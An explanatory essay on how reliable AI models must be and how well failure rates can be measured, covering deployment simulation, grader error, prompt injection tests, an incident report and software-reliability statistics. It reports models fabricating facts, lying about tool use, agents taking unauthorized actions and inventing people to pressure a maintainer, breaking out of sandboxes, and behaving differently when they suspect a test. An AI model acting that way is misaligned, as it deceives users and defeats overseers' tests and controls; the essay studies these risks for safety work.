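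*AI demands unprecedented reliability* rejects the comparison with people. It argues that humanity has always been at the mercy of other humans and has survived, for reasons nobody fully understands, but that this record doesn't extend to a new kind of mind. A comment on *Reliability is way more important than people realized* argues that many jobs were once dangerous for people too, until tools and safeguards made human error matter less, so a model should have to beat a person who has those protections rather than an unaided one.

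Caution also does harm if it prevents AI from curing diseases. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a higher limit, but they doubt that anyone can measure AI's benefits well. Maritime regulators estimated an industry's benefits from company revenues, but this method would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing you and your family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Five minutes is a trivial benefit, whereas a patient with a fatal illness might gladly take a 1% risk of dying in surgery. But patients and astronauts accept risks for themselves, while a company that releases a dangerous model also decides for people who never agreed to the risk.

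Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable once extinction is a possible outcome, even though an outcome's severity is little guide to its probability. For the same reason, a failure budget shouldn't be mistaken for evidence of danger. A budget of 10^-16 expresses what someone would tolerate, and a model might already be well within it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly calls for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind precise-looking figures. In a failure budget, the values of *s* and *b* most need that scrutiny, because they are often guesses and can change the answer a millionfold.

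### When several things have to go wrong

A dangerous output is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. A filter may block it, the company may notice what the user is doing, or the user may fail to carry out the plan. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) represents each route to extinction as a series of layers that must all fail. If layer *j* on route *i* fails with probability *p_ij*, and everything is independent, the total probability is

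*p* = 1 − Π_*i* (1 − Π_*j* *p_ij*)

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Three barriers that each miss 10% of failures would let one in 1,000 through, which relaxes a budget of 10^-10 per dangerous interaction to 10^-7. If a common cause accounts for 10% of each barrier's misses, the beta-factor model implies that about one failure in 93 gets through, and the budget is only about 9 × 10^-9.

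Barriers can also have latent failures, and MIRI's engineer worries that AI training can create them. AI developers sometimes test a model in a simulated situation where it might have a reason to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may learn to deceive them more skillfully. The developers would see better results while the test became useless as a barrier.

How much a developer can rely on barriers depends on who controls the model. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a company can make a model very secure against misuse if it controls all access and uses every available safeguard. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to safeguard. A company that publishes a model's weights can't assume that its own filters and monitoring will be in place when the model fails.

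A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* suggests planning for the case in which every barrier fails. Some nuclear reactors have a core catcher, a floor shaped to spread out molten fuel so that it can't sustain a chain reaction. As an equivalent for AI, the commenter proposes keeping records of all large computing clusters, inspecting them, and having a plan to disconnect any that a rogue system takes over. This would work only if the system needed such clusters and couldn't hide.

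### Many nines on a narrow task

Self-driving cars suggest that learned systems can become very reliable. Another commenter on the same post estimates that human drivers crash about once every 100,000 miles and meet several curves or other hazards per mile, so they handle individual hazards with about six nines of reliability. The commenter says self-driving cars are now about as reliable.

A system with six nines still fails 10,000 times too often for a budget of 10^-10, and ten billion times too often for 10^-16. The commenter also notes that reaching six nines took a lot of work, and that a failure on the road injures or kills a few people, not billions. Further nines may be harder to reach. An engineer who worked on large cloud systems, commenting on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, says that after about three nines each improvement requires far greater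 sacrifices than the last. Engineers have to spend more money, give up features, make changes more slowly and watch the system more closely.

### Reliability without a full specification

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, wrote that post partly in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Achiam had criticized AI safety researchers for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He wanted a written specification for AI, perhaps hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviors and acceptable error tolerances. Byrnes is writing about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself.

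Byrnes's former colleagues built parts for nuclear missiles and for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and the conditions it had to work in. They could calculate its performance from the properties of its components, including the chance that a component would break. Their tests produced detailed measurements to compare with those calculations. This was much more informative than a simple pass, because a mismatch could reveal something nobody had thought of.

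Byrnes thinks the detailed specification cannot carry over to AGI. An engineer can require a sensor to report a measurement every few milliseconds within a certain error. But nobody could have told Jeff Bezos in 1994 how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI doing similar work would face tasks nobody can yet describe, in a world that may have changed a great deal, and would make decisions too quickly for people to check.

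Byrnes still thinks AGI badly needs the rest of the discipline. Engineers could test the Parker probe's parts for heat and radiation, but they couldn't try them inside the sun's atmosphere. His colleagues' component worked there the first time. AGI will likewise have to behave well the first time it has a real opportunity to seize power. The only way he knows to get a new system right on the first attempt is to understand it deeply and check that understanding against a wide variety of safe tests. The specification might then describe the AI's motives instead of its actions. Byrnes admits he doesn't know how to do this and thinks nobody is close.

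He also considers whether it would be enough to specify what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. A capable system that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If the system obeys their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a 300-page list. Either way, engineers would need to understand the system well enough to know that it would comply.

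Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can find and fix problems as they go. Byrnes replies that no safe test can reproduce a world with millions of fast, cooperating AGIs. If a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful doesn't show that the large one is safe.

One commenter would settle for high reliability on narrower problems, such as making a model resist certain kinds of hacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may be useless at high speed in cold rain. He is willing to believe that language models can be that reliable in a specific situation, but says nobody has yet made one that can't be jailbroken. A failure budget has the same weakness if the developer estimates *s* and measures the failure rate only in today's conditions.

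Other commenters think more of ordinary engineering would carry over. One points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, which may be why Byrnes's argument seems counterintuitive to people who work on current models. Another suggests running many AIs together so that the 99.9% that behave well could police the rest, much as unreliable people can form a reliable institution. However, copies of one model could all share a flaw.

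A third suggests specifying only the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could happen, an approach Nancy Leveson developed for preventing industrial accidents. If lightning must never strike a machine, its designers treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent, and they don't need to describe everything else the machine does. For an AI agent, the designers might rule out any state in which it can delete a hospital's records and there is no working backup. They would still have to think of that state before the agent reached it.

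## How often do deployed models misbehave, and how precisely is that known?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured how often their models misbehave in real conversations. The specific failures they counted occurred between about 2 and 320 times per 100,000 replies or conversations. No category is specifically for catastrophic failures, though a few, such as unsafe advice about suicide, cover failures that could lead to a death.

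Other published rates come from stress tests, in which testers deliberately make misbehavior likely. Multiplying a stress-test rate by the number of real-world interactions would usually greatly overestimate the expected number of failures, because ordinary users seldom create those conditions.

### Replaying real conversations

The most detailed figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that tests *deployment simulation*, a way to forecast a new model's failure rates. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders (here GPT-5 Thinking with a separate prompt for each category) count the known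 kinds. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real replies from the new model.

Suppose someone spent ten messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asked for train times. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives the whole conversation and answers the question about trains. If it makes up a timetable and claims to have looked it up, the grader should flag the reply.

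Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, 11 of which concern harmful content, such as sexual material or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, including *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

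| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

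A reply counts as containing a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't. GPT-5.4 did this in about one reply in 310. The observed rates for all 20 categories add up to 1,444 flags per 100,000 replies. Some replies may fall into several categories, so the graders flagged at most about 1.4% of replies.

### How good were the forecasts?

When a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was correct 54% of the time.

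The percentages are based on the same 13 changes, pooled over three releases and limited to harmful content. The simulation predicted 12 of them correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change. The other 14 changes were smaller than 1.5-fold, and neither method did much better than chance on them. The simulation got eight right and Challenging Prompts got nine.

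Williams and colleagues had also registered three hypotheses before they looked at GPT-5.4's real traffic. The first was that the simulation would beat the naive forecast that every rate stays where it was for the previous model. They scored each forecast by

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of flagged replies among *N* real ones. A forecast gets a lower, better score when it makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the data did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

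A few categories determined this result. The simulation's biggest success was correctly predicting that lying about tools would triple. Its biggest failure was predicting that fabricated facts would halve, when they rose. These two effects nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The naive forecast is also hard to beat when rates barely change. The simulation was more accurate than the naive forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Developers care most about the large changes, but they can't tell before release which rates will change that much.

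The second hypothesis, that the simulation would estimate rates better than Challenging Prompts, held in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation because they corrected an error in their calculations after seeing the outcomes. Their first forecasts date from 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. On 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real results, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation.

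Most forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were fairly close. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 and observed at 35.2, a 21-fold difference. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

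### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the failure rate beyond chance had to come from the environment. They isolated the effect of the conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users.

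The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT used, and they have since fixed this. The two kinds of error can also cancel each other, so an accurate forecast might be partly luck.

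Agents are harder to simulate because one run can depend on hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. It gave that model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network access.

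To check whether the simulation was realistic, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With this help, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the roughly 120,000 coding runs came from OpenAI's own staff, and outside customers may use agents very differently.

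The main study covers only ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 series' Thinking models, which reason before they reply, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, the Enterprise plan, the API and Codex. A company that gives an agent access to its customer database would probably use the API or Codex. The failure rates in the table therefore largely exclude the interactions in which a model can do the most damage.

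### The rarest failure a simulation can find

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit appears in the company's announcement, not the paper, but it is consistent with the sample size of about 200,000 conversations from each earlier model. In a sample of that size, a behavior with a rate of one in 200,000 would appear once on average, and not at all 37% of the time.

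Williams and colleagues set a different limit for their third hypothesis, that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They assumed that their audit would detect any new behavior that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000. A behavior with a rate of one in 35,000 (0.00286%) would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviors, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

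The audit found no new behavior, but its sensitivity is mostly assumed. The only evidence for that sensitivity is that the same kind of audit would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior, before GPT-5.1 came out.

Both limits are far too coarse to show whether catastrophic failures are rare enough. One in 200,000 is 50 billion times higher than the failure budget of 10^-16 per interaction. Even if other barriers stopped 99 failures in 100, the limit would still be 500 million times too high. At the rate people used ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, a behavior that occurred once in 200,000 interactions would occur about 13,000 times a day.

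Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can miss rare failures. In their example, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, but that would not help detect a danger that no earlier conversation could trigger.

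### False beliefs in Claude conversations

The Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a subtler kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. It counted conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people let the model make their moral judgments or important personal decisions.

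The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that a government agency or a criminal network was spying on them. At this rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this problem.

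Besides potential harm, the researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

| What happened | Share of conversations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Actions that didn't fit the user's values | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |

Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message Claude wrote may never return to the conversation to say so.

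These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, so they don't show that Claude is worse. Graders flagged GPT-5.4 for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. Anthropic's figure for severe reality distortion is about 15 times higher, at 76 per 100,000, but it counts conversations, which can contain over 100 exchanges. It includes made-up information as well as delusions that Claude confirmed.

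The rate also varies widely by topic. With moderate cases included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of the conversations, which lowers the overall average.

### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

The confidence intervals in Anthropic's study are narrow because the sample was huge, but they account only for sampling error and not for the grader's mistakes, which matter more as failures become rarer.

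Suppose a model's true failure rate is *p*. The grader catches a share *d* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless replies. The measured rate is then

measured rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the grader catches every failure but also flags one in 10,000 harmless replies. A million replies will contain one real failure and about 100 false alarms. The measured rate will be about 101 times the true one, even though the grader correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless replies. At a true rate of one in 10 billion, the same grader would raise about a million false alarms for each real failure.

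In principle, a developer could measure the false-alarm rate and subtract it, but the measurement would have to be extremely precise. People would have to check about 100 million harmless replies by hand to get the standard error down to one in a million, which is still as large as the failure rate itself.

Checking only the flagged replies, about 101 per million, takes much less work, but a service with a billion replies a day would still have 101,000 to check daily. A second grader with the same accuracy would leave only one false alarm for every 100 real failures if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. If it repeated a tenth of the first grader's mistakes, there would be ten false alarms for each real failure. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a developer shouldn't count on independence.

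In OpenAI's own results, the rarest category for GPT-5.4 had 2.2 flags per 100,000 replies. That figure includes false alarms, so the false-alarm rate of the grader for that category can't have been much above 2.2 in 100,000. If the true failure rate were one in a million, a grader with that false-alarm rate would still raise 22 false alarms for every real failure.

OpenAI used the same graders to produce both its forecasts and the observed rates, so the agreement between them doesn't show that the graders are right. If a grader wrongly flagged 50 harmless replies in 100,000, it would do so both before and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate.

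Anthropic compared its classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, with human ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human's, but this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the classifier rated one in 20 moderate cases severe, a third of the cases it called severe would be wrong. An earlier screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor.

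Graders can miss failures because they can't see what the model intended. OpenAI's graders read a model's written reasoning to judge whether the model was deceptive. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip steps in this reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception would then fall even if the models deceived people just as often.

### When people start using a model differently

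Last month's failure rate predicts this month's only if people keep using the model in much the same way. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation.

Fairly large changes in how people used the models had surprisingly little effect on the forecasts. The researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. This suggests that outside auditors, who can't see OpenAI's private data, could make useful forecasts from public conversations.

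But both sets of conversations were ordinary chats, and the failures were common ones. Williams and colleagues say their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. For example, if a developer lets its chatbot send money for the first time, none of the old conversations will include a payment that could go wrong.

Rates can also change over time for reasons nobody has identified. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations that users had chosen to rate and found that moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the people who submitted ratings may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users gave the problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models to please users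 could make the problem worse.

### Failure rates in stress tests

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. An agent looking for a cheap hotel might open a page with invisible text that tells it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Developers measure how often such attacks succeed, and the success rate depends heavily on how many times the attacker can try.

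In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower probably because some attacks were much less likely to work than others, even when repeated.

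The agent's task and its safeguards matter as much. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even over 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a test of browser use, Anthropic found that better safeguards cut the success rate of individual attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

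Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though that result would not be surprising even if the true rate were 1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

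Companies are difficult to compare on this measure. VentureBeat compared safety documents from around May 2026 and found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for four settings, OpenAI published a single score for one setting, and Google published none.

The failure rate in real use depends on how often agents encounter attacks, as well as on these percentages. If one browsing task in 10,000 (an invented figure) included an attack and 2% of attacks succeeded, the failure rate would be two in a million tasks. That rate would rise as soon as attackers planted more malicious pages.

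In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted a more alarming kind of failure, in which AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking exercise by agents from seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of those attempts. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

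| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 11% to 35%, but they were not, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting actions would exaggerate how often agents decided to misbehave.

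The test conditions were also very unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made success within the rules appear impossible. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. The test shows that these models can behave this way, but the 21% figure can't be used to estimate how many deployed agents do.

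### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It makes stress-test results harder to interpret, because a model might behave better when its input looks like a test.

Most tests are easy for a model to spot. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as real use or tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Building simulations from real conversations therefore mostly keeps the model from recognizing them as tests. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

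The simulation still left out some cues that make the model suspect a test. GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, but it did so about two and a half times as often in real conversations as in simulated ones. A comment on a forum post about the study, which has the same title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

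Anthropic gave its newest models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

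The improvement could be real, or Mythos 5.2 could be better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model breaks out in 3% of all tests. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, it breaks out in 30% of the rest. But if it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the 3% is accurate.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is closer to the truth. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic reported that awareness of a test influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

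Awareness of being tested could make behavior worse, because an agent that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may see nothing wrong with attacking a company. AISI could not determine to what extent the agents in its July test believed they were in a fictional scenario.

### From minor failures to catastrophic ones

Real use provides plenty of data on minor failures, so it is tempting to estimate the rate of catastrophic ones from them. If one reply in 310 contains a fabricated fact, perhaps one fabrication in a billion leads to a catastrophe. The calculation is

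catastrophe rate = minor failure rate × chance that a minor failure becomes a catastrophe + rate of catastrophes that begin some other way

OpenAI has measured the minor failure rate to within a factor of about two, but nobody has measured the other two quantities. If the chance of escalation could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a trillion, the first part of the sum is uncertain by a factor of a million, even if a company counts fabricated facts precisely.

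Even among minor failures, the rate of one doesn't predict the rate of another. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools became three times as common, while needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half. Flags for hate doubled, but flags for help with violent crime fell by more than a third. A catastrophic failure may have even less in common with these failures than they have with one another.

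Some catastrophes might not begin with a minor failure. A model that behaved well only until it had an opportunity to seize power could have very few minor failures on record. Developers also find common failures easily and train models to avoid them, which makes those failures rarer, but they don't do this for failures that have never appeared in a sample.

A measured rate puts an upper limit on the failures that the grader would have caught. If the grader would count every reply that gave real help with a massacre as violent wrongdoing, then GPT-5.4 gave such help in at most about 16 of every 100,000 replies. This limit is too high to be useful, because it is more than a trillion times a budget of 10^-16.

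Anthropic states its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised that estimate from "very low" to "low" because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain. The estimate rose even though Mythos 5.1 broke out of the weak sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5.

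## How much failure-free testing would prove a very low rate?

OpenAI's simulations can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A developer that wants to claim a much lower rate can run a much larger test and hope that nothing goes wrong. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is about exp(−*np*). When they do all succeed, the developer can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't reject satisfies

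exp(−*np*) = 0.05

so *p* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or almost exactly 3/*n*. This is the *zero-failure bound*. To claim a rate of one in a billion, a developer needs about three billion tests without a failure. For 99% confidence it needs 4.6 billion, according to the tables that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, drew up for industrial safety systems. If one test fails, the requirement for 95% confidence rises from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion.

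The bound is only an upper limit. A model that never fails will pass the test, but so will one in 20 models whose failure rate is exactly 3/*n*.

### What the tests would cost

Suppose a reply uses 1,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, so it costs one cent, and an hour-long agent run costs $10. Readers can scale the results to a particular model's current price.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Tests without a failure (95% confidence) | Cost for replies | Cost for agent runs |
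|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | $30 million | $30 billion |
| 10^-10 | 30 billion | $300 million | $300 billion |
| 10^-16 | 3 × 10^16 | $300 trillion | $300 quadrillion |

A large AI company could afford enough testing to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion for single replies. Testing to demonstrate the budgeted rate of 10^-16 per interaction would cost more than the world economy produces in a year.

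Someone also has to check the replies. At a minute each, checking three billion by hand would take 50 million hours, which is a year's work for about 25,000 people. A model could check them faster, but even a tiny false-alarm rate would produce so many false alarms that any real failure would be hard to find.

Testing only the dangerous interactions would be far cheaper, provided the developer could identify them and test them in their real proportions. Testing against the earlier budget of 10^-8 per dangerous interaction, which relies on other barriers, would take 300 million tests and cost $3 million at a cent each. If the developer instead drew interactions at random and only one in a million was dangerous, it would need 300 trillion tests, costing $3 trillion.

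### Conditions for the bound

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote for engineers who want to declare a program safe based on its hours without failure. They accept this only if each use is independent of the others, the failure probability stays constant and somebody detects every failure. They also insist that the inputs in future use follow exactly the same distribution as in the test, not just a similar one.

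Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and the program then stops doing its normal job. The test records don't contain that combination because nobody used the mode in normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even though every other input matches the records. Similarly, a jailbreak that spreads online after a chatbot's release could cause failures that earlier testing didn't reveal.

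The conditions can also fail in ways the developer has ruled out. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Independence is hard to establish for software that retains information between inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss an operating system with records of 100 million failure-free hours. They argue that one trial lasts from switching the system on to switching it off, so a month of operation may count as a single trial. Similarly, a thousand tasks by an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next aren't a thousand independent tests, because a mistaken note on the first day can affect every later task.

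### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that nobody could test flight software to the standard that aviation sets for catastrophic failures. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but they thought a test could rarely use more than ten copies because such systems were very expensive.

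Engineers had hoped to avoid this wait with *reliability-growth models*. They test a program until it fails, fix the bug, test it again and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. The curve then predicts the rate after the latest fix, without a long test of the final version.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how long it would take to reach a very low failure rate by fixing bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of repair. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the rate about fourfold. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which engineers would reach on that curve after fixing 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would appear only once in about 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment,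 finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Even this assumes that the curve holds at rates hundreds of billions of times lower than any in the data. A developer that trains a model against each newly discovered jailbreak is in a similar position. Discoveries may become rarer, but the remaining jailbreaks take increasingly long to find, and a trend among common jailbreaks is poor evidence about very rare ones.

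A majority vote among separately written programs would avoid the long testing only if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson had already found that they may not, and Butler and Finelli added that testing couldn't establish independence for very reliable programs.

Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, a given pair will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent and the system about 300 times as reliable as it really was. To avoid this mistake, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Similarly, a developer with two AI safety filters that each miss one harmful output in 10,000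 would need about 300 million harmful outputs to show that both miss the same output only once in 100 million.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that are rarely used but quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same reliability takes about 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million years. A popular chatbot, by contrast, handles thousands of messages every second, so an acceptable failure rate per hour requires a far lower failure rate per message.

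### A reactor test that was feasible

Testing works for modest targets. In the 1990s, a utility company tested the software that would shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The company had to show no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, because the plant also had a simpler backup system. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the plan to run 5,000 on a simulator. All sides agreed that they could recognize every failure and that the simulated emergencies were representative.

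Littlewood and Wright wanted to know what should happen if the software failed and the engineers fixed it. Simply repeating the test ignores the bad news. Software that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it would eventually pass if the engineers kept trying. They therefore made the next test depend on when the failure occurred:

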